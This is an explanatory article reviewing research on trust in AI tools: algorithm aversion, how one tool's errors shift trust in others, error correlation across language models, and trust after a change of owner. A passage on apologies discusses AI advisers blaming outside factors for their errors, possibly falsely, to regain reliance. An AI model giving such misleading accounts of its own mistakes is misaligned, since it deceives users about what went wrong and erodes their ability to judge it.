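# How trust in AI tools changes after errors and new ownership, and whether it carries over from one tool to another

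## What trust in a tool is, and when one failure is evidence about another

Trust in an AI tool is a person's willingness to depend on it when it could fail. Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied trust in autopilots, ship navigation systems and the automatic controllers in paper mills. They worried mainly that operators trusted these machines too much or too little. AI products have added the questions of whether one tool's mistake makes people trust other tools less, and whether trust in a tool changes when another company buys it but the product stays the same.

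Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a source and it gives the authors, journal and year of a paper that does not exist. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a case of this kind, in which a Delaware federal magistrate judge found three attorneys in breach of professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. Later that day, the same user needs a map app to find an unfamiliar address, learns that a clinic uses a medical AI to help with diagnoses, and wonders whether to put the original question to a rival company's chatbot. People call all of these tools "AI". The invented paper is some evidence about how reliable each one is, but surely stronger evidence about some than others.

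### Attitude and behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition of trust is still among the most cited, Lee and See argued that trust is an attitude, where other definitions had treated it as an intention or a behaviour. They held that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, such as taking the tool's advice, switching on the autopilot or keeping the app installed. An operator may trust a system fully and still leave it off because engaging it would take more time than the situation allows, and defining trust as use would mean classing that operator as distrustful.

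People can also report low trust in a tool and still rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students complained that AI reasons shallowly, invents things and is bad at mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily, partly because nothing else could help them at two in the morning. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural experiment in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their own judgements about as much after advice from either. So a user may accurately tell a pollster that an invented citation ruined their trust in a chatbot and still use it the next morning.

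Trust in a tool is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is. Lee and See drew calibrated trust as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They also described two ways trust can be fine-grained. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts the parts of a system separately; when it is low, they judge the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes as capability changes over time, including changes caused by a new situation.

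*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a causal condition from the same literature: trust is calibrated when the tool's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a user who trusts an accurate map app because of its logo does not have calibrated trust. The same paper notes that researchers usually test calibration by changing how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people rely on it. That is a sensible experiment, but it measures reliance rather than the attitude of trust.

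### Competence, integrity and the object of trust

Trust in a tool can mean competence trust, the belief that the tool or its maker can do the job well, or integrity trust, the belief that its maker or owner is honest and means users well. Everett and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "performance trust" and "moral trust", but in their version people may place moral trust in the AI itself and judge whether it is sincere.

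Some philosophers think this last step is a mistake. They argue that software has no motives, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but it makes no sense to talk of trusting it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not philosophers think they should. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Most of the evidence on errors and new ownership can be interpreted without settling this dispute, because users can place integrity trust in companies, which consist of people who can lie.

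An invented citation is primarily a failure of competence, but many users call it lying, and some will conclude that the company knew about the problem and sold the product anyway. A weakness in the technology is a reason to doubt other tools that use it, whoever makes them, whereas dishonesty at the company is a reason to doubt everything the company controls, which might include a map app that works perfectly.

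A person may trust or distrust the tool, its maker, its owner, or AI in general. The maker and owner are usually the same company, but after a sale the same engineers may keep working on the tool while different people decide what happens to users' data. Lee and See reported a similar distinction from research on workplaces. Employees' trust in a supervisor depended on that person's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated them justly.

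Everett and colleagues mainly argue that "trust in AI" is not one thing. In a global survey of 48,340 people that they cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. In another preprint, which covered 20 systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A useful question about trust therefore has to specify the AI and its job.

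The argument is convincing about levels of trust but settles less about changes in trust. A person can trust a map app far more than a chatbot and still lose the same amount of trust in both after the chatbot fails, which would leave the ranking unchanged. To find out whether trust carries over from one tool to another, researchers need to measure whether trust in the second tool changes after the first one fails.

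### What the measurements catch

The cheapest way to measure trust is with a single survey question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", which pollsters can repeat for years. But when the question is about "AI", one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of self-driving cars.

On longer scales, people rate their agreement with several statements. The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" and has no subscales, so its total mixes competence with integrity. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues validated that scale for current AI applications and cut it down to three items. Scores on both versions changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Other scales measure the parts separately.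 Everett and colleagues list a 16-item measure with separate scores for reliability, capability, sincerity and ethicality, and a 19-item questionnaire with its own section on the developers. Separate scores are especially useful after a sale, when users may think worse of the owner but no worse of the product. A mixed total would then show a modest drop in "trust" without identifying the source.

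Measuring reliance requires observing behaviour, which in the laboratory usually means observing how people respond to advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their decision. Researchers use such data to compute how often people agree with the AI, how often they switch after seeing its advice, or the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. For someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5.

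None of those figures measures whether following the advice was wise. To measure that, researchers separately count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people can tell good advice from bad. They also note that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so there is little evidence on professionals.

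Outside the laboratory, researchers can measure reliance by installations, visits and time spent. These records cover large numbers of people and real stakes, but they are poor evidence about attitudes, since people also keep an app out of habit, because their friends use it, or because an employer requires it.

How a survey tracks trust over time also affects which changes it can detect. In a repeated cross-section, pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time; in a panel survey, they return to the same people. Suppose 50% of adults trust a chatbot in January and 50% in June. A repeated cross-section would show no change, but a panel might show that 15% of adults stopped trusting it while another 15% started. Surveying only current users can be even more misleading, because if people who distrust a new owner leave the platform, average trust among the remaining users rises without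 anyone changing their mind. A panel that keeps surveying people who leave avoids this problem, but panels also lose members, and people who expect to be asked the same questions again may pay more attention to the subject than others do. Everett and colleagues note that much of the research they review is cross-sectional and call for more studies that follow trust over time.

### How much carry-over is reasonable

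Carry-over, also called spillover, is a change in trust in one thing caused by what another thing did. Some of it is ordinary learning, so people are not necessarily irrational if they trust a second tool less after the first one fails. A simple model gives a figure for how much of the carry-over is learning.

Think of the user's belief about each tool's error rate as an average for such tools plus two uncertain parts. One part is common to all the tools in question: perhaps the whole technology is worse than its reputation. The other belongs to the single tool. Write r for the share of the uncertainty that is common:

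r = common variance ÷ (common variance + tool's own variance)

change for tool B = r × change for tool A

The second line holds because bad news about A comes from the common part, A's own part, or both. Without further information, the best guess is to divide the news between the two parts in proportion to their variances, and only the common part's share applies to B. This is the standard regression formula, which is exact when both parts follow bell curves and the user is equally unsure about the two tools.

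A user might believe that a chatbot gets 90% of citations right, then lower that estimate to 70% after it invents several. If the variance of the part common to all chatbots was 100 (a typical error of 10 percentage points) and the variance of this chatbot's own part was 300 (about 17 points), then r, the common part's share of the total, is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. So 5 points of the 20-point fall apply to chatbots in general, and the other 15 only to this one. The user should therefore lower their expected accuracy for tool B by 5 points, for example from 85% to 80%.

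More evidence of A's errors should lower the user's estimates for both A and B further, but the ratio between the two falls stays the same. One invented citation might lower the estimate for A by 4 points and a dozen might lower it by 20, and the estimate for B should fall by a quarter as much in each case. Experience with B reduces the carry-over. A user who has followed the map app on a thousand journeys has little doubt left about how reliable it is, so the chatbot's inventions should barely change that estimate. Reasonable carry-over is therefore largest for tools that people have not yet tried.

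Real tools share more than one thing, and the common part can have layers. The variances in the table are made up and again add up to 400: 20 shared by everything called AI, 80 shared by tools that run on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), 40 shared by one company's products, and 260 specific to the single tool. The chatbot that failed has again lost 20 points.

| Tool B | What it shares with the failed chatbot | r | Reasonable fall |
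|---|---|---|---|
| Another chatbot from the same company | AI, language model, company | 0.35 | 7 points |
| A rival's chatbot | AI, language model | 0.25 | 5 points |
| A medical assistant from another company that runs on a language model | AI, language model | 0.25 | 5 points |
| A map app from the same company | AI, company | 0.15 | 3 points |
| A map app from another company | AI | 0.05 | 1 point |
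| A scan reader from another company, without a language model | AI | 0.05 | 1 point |

"Medical AI" appears in two rows because the phrase covers different things. A patient who hears only the label can't tell which row applies, and may reasonably choose an estimate between the two. Psychologists use the term "perceived homogeneity" for the belief that members of a group are much alike. In this model, that belief means a high r.

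The formula is about expected accuracy, which is part of competence. Applying it to ratings of trust assumes that trust rises and falls with expected accuracy. Doubts about honesty would need separate variances, with far more weight on the company layer.

### Do language models fail alike?

For the rival chatbot, at least, there is some evidence for estimating r. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the opening case. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it. The share of responses with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were invented.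 *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same spread in computer science, from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

A spread that wide means that much of a tool's error rate is specific to that tool. Rates scattered evenly between 10% and 98% would have a standard deviation of about 25 points. If a user's guess about the average chatbot could easily be off by 15 points, r is 15² ÷ (15² + 25²), or roughly 0.26. A user who knows less about chatbots in general should carry over more from one to another. A user who has read Topaz and colleagues should carry over almost nothing, because they already know the average (about 55% invented, and 35% for the tested models first released in 2026) and a single chatbot's failure adds little to it. Both studies asked models to produce references by themselves, and Topaz and colleagues warn that results may differ for systems that can search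 the web.

The company's name is a weak guide to whether a model will cite real papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in 76% of its responses, while OpenAI's two downloadable models invented references in 79% and 89% of theirs. For this task, the company layer in the table should probably have a weight below 40.

Other researchers have looked at whether models miss the same questions, which is a different quantity. Two chatbots could each fail on one question in ten without ever missing the same one. They could also have very different error rates and still miss many of the same questions. Overlap in mistakes works as r for the narrower decision of whether to believe the rival's answer to the same question the first chatbot just got wrong.

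For that decision, r is higher. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 current models and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two models each miss one question in ten and their errors have a correlation of 0.46, learning that the first missed a question raises the second's chance of missing it from 10% to about 51%. Switching to another company's model helps only slightly. On the easier mix, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families, and on the harder test the two figures were almost equal.

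*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Some of the correlation must come from the events themselves, since an outcome that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong at once. These correlations are best read as an upper end for r, and only for forecasting.

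When models get the same question wrong, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picking. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. When a user checks one chatbot against another, agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and using better models may not fix this.

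Researchers disagree about what the overlap means. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is. Much of the apparent overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Models had looked alike because they all passed the easy questions and failed the hard ones. But within a group of similar models, the method can't distinguish a weakness they all share from a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models. When they analysed those models alone, the overlap vanished there too, and it came back as they added models from other companies. The measured overlap therefore depends on which models the analyst compares, so nobody can measure one true value of r.

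If difficulty explains most of the overlap, the user with the invented citation has mainly learned that obscure references are hard for chatbots. That lesson applies to the rival when the user asks it for the same reference, and much less when the user asks it to translate a letter. (Experimenters have directly measured how far trust moves between tasks within a single assistant.) A defensible r for the rival is therefore around 0.25 on citations in general and 0.4 or a little more on the identical question. None of these studies covers map apps or scan readers. Their r values are low because we reason that they share little with a chatbot beyond being called AI.

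### When the owner changes

A sale gives users no new failure to learn from. It makes the tool's past record a poorer guide to its future, because the new owner may dismiss staff, rewrite the rules or find other uses for the data. The same arithmetic applies if the tool before the sale and the tool after it count as two related tools. Let k be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the old record still deserves:

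expectation after the sale = k × old record + (1 − k) × what the user expects of this owner's tools

Suppose the user rates the tool at 90 out of 100 on its record, would expect 70 from an unfamiliar product of the buyer, and sets k at 0.75. After the sale, the user's expectation of the tool falls to 85. If the tool's record had earned it only 50, the expectation would rise to 55. If the record were still 90 but the user expected 95 from the buyer, it would rise to about 91. The same sale can therefore reasonably raise one user's trust and lower another's when they have opposite opinions of the buyer.

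The weight k should also differ between competence trust and integrity trust. On the day after a sale the software is usually the same, so the record of competence keeps nearly all its value. The evidence of honesty came from the conduct of people who may no longer be in charge, so it should get a lower k. A sale ought to affect integrity trust first, and competence trust only later, if the product changes. A survey that combines the two in one score would obscure this difference.

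Lee and See's idea of temporal specificity also applies here, since they meant it to cover how people should adjust their trust when circumstances change what a system can do. After a sale, the old record is weaker evidence, so each new observation deserves more weight for a while than it would have had before. Long-standing users can reasonably lose more trust after an outage than they would have under the previous owner, and gain more after a few months of good service.

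## Experiments on trust in the tool that made the mistake

Knowing how a failure affects trust in the tool that failed helps in judging whether it also damages trust in other tools. In the usual experiment, participants watch a tool give advice or make forecasts, see it get something wrong, and then rate their trust in it or decide whether to use it again.

The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group. If that group never saw the tool perform, the difference reflects the effect of seeing both its successes and its mistakes. If the group saw the tool perform flawlessly, the difference comes from the mistake. To find out whether people treat machines more harshly than humans, researchers need a group that saw a human make the same mistake.

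### Algorithm aversion

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. The algorithms were statistical models, far simpler than a chatbot.

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A model built from the same kind of data also made predictions. Some participants spent 15 rounds comparing the model's predictions with the true results, some did the same with their own predictions, some saw both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions or their own for all of the next ten students, at a dollar for each prediction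 within five percentiles of the truth.

Betting on the model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better. Even so, they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. This gap was in the same direction each time but varied in size. The reported test statistics correspond to a gap of about 41 percentage points in the first experiment, 13 and 16 points in the two airline experiments, and 24 points in an experiment where the alternative was another participant's predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 people, because some similar studies had given weaker results.

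Seeing the model perform also lowered people's confidence in it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had, while confidence in their own predictions was nearly the same in both groups. Those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and in the human, but most of them bet on the human, so a survey of confidence alone would have understated the loss in reliance.

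Some of the loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who had watched the model for ten rounds expected about 15. Expectations of human forecasters also fell by about half once people had seen any forecasts, from 17 states to roughly 9, when the true figure was 2. By that measure, people lost confidence in humans at least as quickly as in the model, which fits poorly with the paper's thesis that they give up on algorithms more quickly. Their mistake was in choosing whether to bet on the model or themselves. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with only 55% of those who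 had.

### Machines against humans

In Dietvorst and colleagues' account of algorithm aversion, people start out willing to use an algorithm but lose more trust in it after it makes errors than they would in a human who made the same errors. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on both points.

People's initial willingness to rely on an AI tool depends on the task. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, offered people a choice between a psychologist and an algorithm to evaluate someone's personality. Only 27% chose the algorithm, although they had no information about either one's record and had not seen the algorithm make an error. The result was the opposite for investment advice. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, showed 189 South Korean adults the same fund recommendation and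 told them that it came from either certified experts or an AI adviser. Trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. An experimenter who looked only at choices after an error could easily blame the error for reluctance that existed before it.

In a second experiment, Han and Ko gave 294 people three rounds of advice. Some received a bad recommendation in the second round and saw the fund lose money. Their trust was then nearly a point lower on the seven-point scale than among people whose advice had stayed accurate. The effect was large for one error, but it did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers.

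There is evidence that people reduce their reliance on an AI more than on a human after a mistake. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of a research paper of the same name, describes two studies in which an adviser made accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. After the error and an apology, the weight of advice had fallen by 0.45 for an AI and by 0.34 for a human expert. A fall of 0.45 means that someone who had been moving 70% of the way towards the AI's advice would now move only 25% of the way. Participants' stated confidence showed no such difference between the AI and the human.

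*Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the European Conference on Information Systems, compared a "digital human", an AI agent designed to seem highly human, with an ordinary point-and-click interface. When neither made errors, people trusted the digital human more. Errors reduced trust in the digital human significantly more than trust in the interface. This result also goes against the theory that people are more forgiving of advisers that seem human.

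Mücksch and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion cannot be observed among users of digital humans. That conclusion is too strong, because both of their systems were machines and the experiment did not test whether users would have forgiven a real person for the same error. A more ordinary explanation is that the digital human had more trust to lose. Either way, a company that gives its assistant a face and a warm manner should not expect users to be more patient with it.

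### Timing, severity and the first few days

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when an error happened and how severe it was, whereas most of these experiments vary only whether one happens. They asked 364 people to imagine themselves as either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each participant watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. Combining these four possibilities with two settings and two levels of severity gave 16 conditions.

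On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.03 after severe mistakes and 3.27 after minor ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came there. In the military setting, trust after a severe final mistake was about 0.85 points lower than among people who saw no mistakes. In the social media setting, no comparison with people who saw no mistakes was significant.

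A sensible user ought to consider how much harm a tool's errors do as well as how often they occur. It is harder to justify letting the timing of an error affect trust. Thirteen correct answers and one wrong one are the same record in any order, unless the user has reason to think the tool is getting better or worse. Freel and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit the effect of timing by arranging for a session to end with the tool performing well.

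The experiment had only about 23 people in each condition, which is few for what it tried to measure. When Freel and colleagues left out the error-free groups, the extra damage from combining severity with lateness was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Participants also gave their ratings after the final image, so those who saw a late error had no chance to see good answers afterward and change their minds. One person whose AI failed on the first image reported going from thinking it bad to finding it "surprisingly really good". Freel and colleagues also cite two robot studies with conflicting results. Late failures did more damage in one, and severe early failures did more in the other.

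*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions outside the laboratory over 18 days, with advice from a human or an algorithm. Participants used inaccurate advice less when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a human. This difference was large at first and then shrank, roughly along a logarithmic curve.

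This is not evidence of forgiveness, because these advisers were inaccurate, rather than having failed once and then been corrected. People also used the inaccurate algorithm's advice less than the inaccurate human's across the whole period. Chacon and colleagues conclude that first impressions produce large changes in advice-taking at the beginning, which later stabilise. On this reading, each further day changed people's behaviour less. On a logarithmic curve starting at day 1, half of all the change over 18 days happens by about day 4.

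The experiment by Freel and colleagues suggests that last impressions count most, and the one by Chacon and colleagues suggests that first impressions do, but they measured different things. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating just after a 14-image session, when the final image was fresh in people's minds. Chacon and colleagues observed how much people used advice day after day, so any single answer became a small part of what people knew about the adviser.

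### Making the algorithm normal, or showing that it learns

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people judge whichever option is new more harshly, and in most experiments that is the algorithm. They wrote two scenarios. In one, with 594 participants, a college tests an admissions method on old applications, and the method fails to identify 16 of 30 students who never graduated. In the other, with 605 participants, a quality check misses 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

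Participants read that either the human or the algorithm was the established method, which had been in the role for ten years, was used by 85% of the field, and was essential to the system. They also read that one of the two, not always the established one, had made the errors. They then recommended a human or an algorithm for future use. The table gives the share who recommended the one that had made the errors.

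| Scenario | Established method | Human erred, still recommended | Algorithm erred, still recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| College admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was the established method, the usual preference for the human disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other. Most of that change came from lower support for the human. In the admissions scenario, support for the erring human fell by 37 points, while support for the erring algorithm rose by only 8 or 9, and four in five participants still wanted to replace the algorithm. Participants also still judged the algorithm's errors as worse than the human's, though the gap on a six-point scale of severity and concern shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 for admissions and from 0.69 to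 0.23 for loudspeakers.

Tariq and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the status quo, but some of it may be reasonable. Ten years of use across most of an industry is evidence that a method works tolerably well, and replacing something essential is expensive. A better test of the bias would describe the method as familiar without implying a track record. If the finding holds for products that people actually use, fewer people should stop using a chatbot because of its errors as chatbots become the ordinary way to do a job, even if they still think the errors are serious.

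Reich and colleagues tried to change what people infer from an error. They told participants that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality correctly 80% of the time. Participants rated the psychologist's capacity to learn from mistakes at 5.77 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 4.48. If an algorithm can't learn from its mistakes, people have reason to expect more of them.

They therefore showed some participants an algorithm whose record had improved, from 60% correct in the first three months to 70% over six months and 80% over the year. In a choice with a small bonus at stake, 66% picked this algorithm over a psychologist. When participants saw only the final figure of 80%, 51% picked it, compared with the 27% mentioned earlier who did so with no record at all. More than half of the increase from 27% to 66% therefore came from showing people any track record, even one that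 included errors. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of algorithm aversion, in which learning about errors should drive people away. People may react quite differently to reading a summary of errors than to watching them happen one by one.

The improving record also showed better recent performance than the flat one. If the algorithm handled the same number of cases each month, averages of 70% over the first six months and 80% over the full year mean it got 90% right in the second half. People then had good reason to choose it more often, whatever they thought about its ability to learn.

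Changing the label also made people more willing to use an algorithm, but this effect is harder to explain as reasonable. When the task was to estimate the quality of a piece of art, 44% of participants preferred an "algorithm" to their own judgement, but 67% preferred a "machine learning algorithm". The second label describes how the software was made, not how accurately it judges art. A company could use it to win back users without fixing anything, which would increase reliance but leave trust no better calibrated.

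### Explanations and apologies

In Han and Ko's three-round experiment, half of the people who received the bad recommendation then read an explanation of why the investment lost money, such as a decline in the biotech sector. They also read about the adviser's limitations and how to interpret later advice. The other half went straight to the third round. Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more with the explanation.

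The benefit looks much smaller in the averages. Trust rose from 4.50 in the first round to 4.75 in the third with an explanation, and from 4.55 to 4.73 without one. Because the two groups started and finished almost level, any larger difference between them must have been in round two. But in the order of events that Han and Ko describe, participants rated their trust in that round before anyone read an explanation. The experiment is decent evidence that trust can recover from one error within one more round, but weak evidence that the explanation caused the recovery.

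Trust also rose among people who never saw an error, from 4.60 to 4.88. Han and Ko suggest that repeated exposure to a structured advisory process may raise confidence by itself. Recovery is therefore better measured against the error-free group than against people's own starting level of trust. People who saw an error gained 0.25 points with an explanation and 0.18 without one, compared with 0.28 in the error-free group. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more afterwards.

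Apologies repair trust less consistently. In the studies that OwnYourAI summarises, the adviser gave no apology, a simple apology, an apology that blamed its own limitations, or one that blamed outside factors. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair reliance or confidence. When the task was to estimate weights, blaming outside factors restored more reliance on the AI than admitting its own limitations did, and it worked better for the AI than for a human expert. When the task was to score attractiveness, adding a reason to the apology made no significant difference.

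*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with only 37 participants, points the other way. It reports that people found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. People can like an agent for admitting a mistake and still give less weight to its next estimate. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examined which of three kinds of chatbot apology 162 people preferred, but a preferred apology does not necessarily bring users back.

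How well an apology or denial repairs trust also seems to depend on the listener. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, both worked better among people who ascribed more conscious experience to the robot. This suggests that these people responded more to the robot as a social partner than to what it admitted. An apology probably does little for someone who sees the robot as only a program. The evidence on medical chatbots is also uncertain, and *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes earlier findings on taking responsibility as mixed.

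In the weight-guessing task, the AI's successful excuse was that the information people had given it lacked similar images. With most commercial tools, the maker is responsible for choosing that information, so a user who accepts the excuse has less reason to doubt the tool's design and more reason to doubt the company. Researchers who asked only about the tool would find that the excuse had repaired trust. If the excuse is false, the company has regained some competence trust but risks losing integrity trust when users find out. The researchers accept that such deceit might be permissible in some cases, such as keeping people calm while a navigation aid guides them. That argument seems hard to extend to a chatbot that has invented a legal citation.

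### From minutes to months

The admissions task took about 20 minutes, the image task about 14, and the three rounds of financial advice 15 to 20. Experiments this short can establish that an error causes an immediate loss of trust, because participants are randomly assigned to see the error or not. They provide much weaker evidence of how large the loss would be for an established user, or how long it would last.

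One problem is that participants have no history with the tool. If it has been right 13 times and then errs once, its record drops from 100% to 93%. After a thousand correct answers, the same error lowers the record only to 99.9%. An error in the laboratory is therefore likely to reduce trust more than it would for a long-standing user. On the other hand, Han and Ko's investors lost no money, and Freel and colleagues' operators only imagined the danger. Errors that do real harm could easily damage trust more, and the record after fatal crashes is a better place to look for that effect.

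The design of the task also affects whether people can return to a tool they have abandoned. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants commit to one forecaster for all ten paid predictions and gave them no feedback along the way, so nobody who abandoned the model could go back to it. Chacon and colleagues observed people's use of advice day by day, so theirs is the best of these experiments for studying how long changes in trust last, though 18 days of financial predictions is a short time.

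Han and Ko's design had the opposite restriction, since everybody went on to a third round, where trust recovered. A real investor could have closed the account after the second round and never seen the adviser improve. Outside the laboratory, recovery may depend less on how forgiving people are than on whether they keep using the tool long enough to get new evidence.

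## Experiments in which people read about one AI's failure and judge another

A user who gives up on one AI tool usually needs another tool for the same job, and the replacement may well be an AI too. Researchers test whether the first tool's failure lowers people's opinion of the replacement by having them read a short account of one AI failing and then judge a different AI.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). They conducted 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance. Their main finding is that people generalise one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than they generalise one person's failure to another person, an effect they called algorithmic transference. They focused on government because AI is spreading quickly there and the press reports its failures. They asked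 participants what they expected of the second algorithm or official and, in some studies, whether they would apply for the service at all. They did not ask which one participants preferred, because citizens usually can't choose whether an official or a program handles their claim.

### From Arkansas to Kentucky

In the first study, 205 people read an article based on a real news story. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her hours and cut them to 32, with no explanation and no chance to object. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and the other half read that a person had.

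Participants who had read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The others rated how likely a person doing that job in Kentucky was to make the same mistake. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a fairly small gap of 0.36 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one judging the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

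Longoni and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with different stories and participants. The second row of the table comes from a sample matched to the US population, and the third from people who worked or had trained in computing and high technology.

| Failure in the story | What participants judged | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care hours in Arkansas | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
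| Welfare payments in Britain | Social security benefits in Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | Fraud checks in the participant's own state | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | Unemployment benefits in Arkansas | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Aid to poor families in Michigan | The same aid in the participant's own state | 5.24 | 4.24 |
| Complaints to a federal consumer agency | Complaints to the state's consumer agency | 5.32 | 4.40 |

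In these experiments, the second algorithm always does nearly the same job as the first. In the least similar pair, the first handles British welfare payments and the second handles American social security. A good deal of carry-over would be reasonable between tools this similar, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a failed benefits calculator makes people doubt a map app or a medical scan reader.

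### A gap is not a fall

Everyone in these studies read about a failure. Nobody rated Kentucky's algorithm without first hearing about Arkansas, so the studies can't show that the story made anyone's opinion of it worse. The gap they measured has two parts:

gap = (prior doubt about algorithms − prior doubt about people) + (carry-over between algorithms − carry-over between people)

If people already expected benefits algorithms to be half a point worse than officials, the whole gap in the first study could have existed before anyone read about Arkansas. But Dietvorst and colleagues' participants began with much higher expectations of a statistical model than of a human forecaster. If people also start out expecting more of benefits algorithms than of officials, carry-over between algorithms must be larger than the gap. Two more groups, who rated Kentucky's algorithm or official without reading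 about Arkansas, would have provided a measure of these starting expectations.

The wording of the question is another problem, because participants rated how likely the algorithm was to "make wrong calculations" but not how many it would make. A program that processes a whole state's claims will almost certainly get some of them wrong, so a participant could reasonably answer 6 or 7 without thinking about Arkansas. The human version of the British story is also hard to believe, because one person miscalculates welfare payments across a country. Readers may have pictured that person as one official among thousands, but the algorithm as the entire system.

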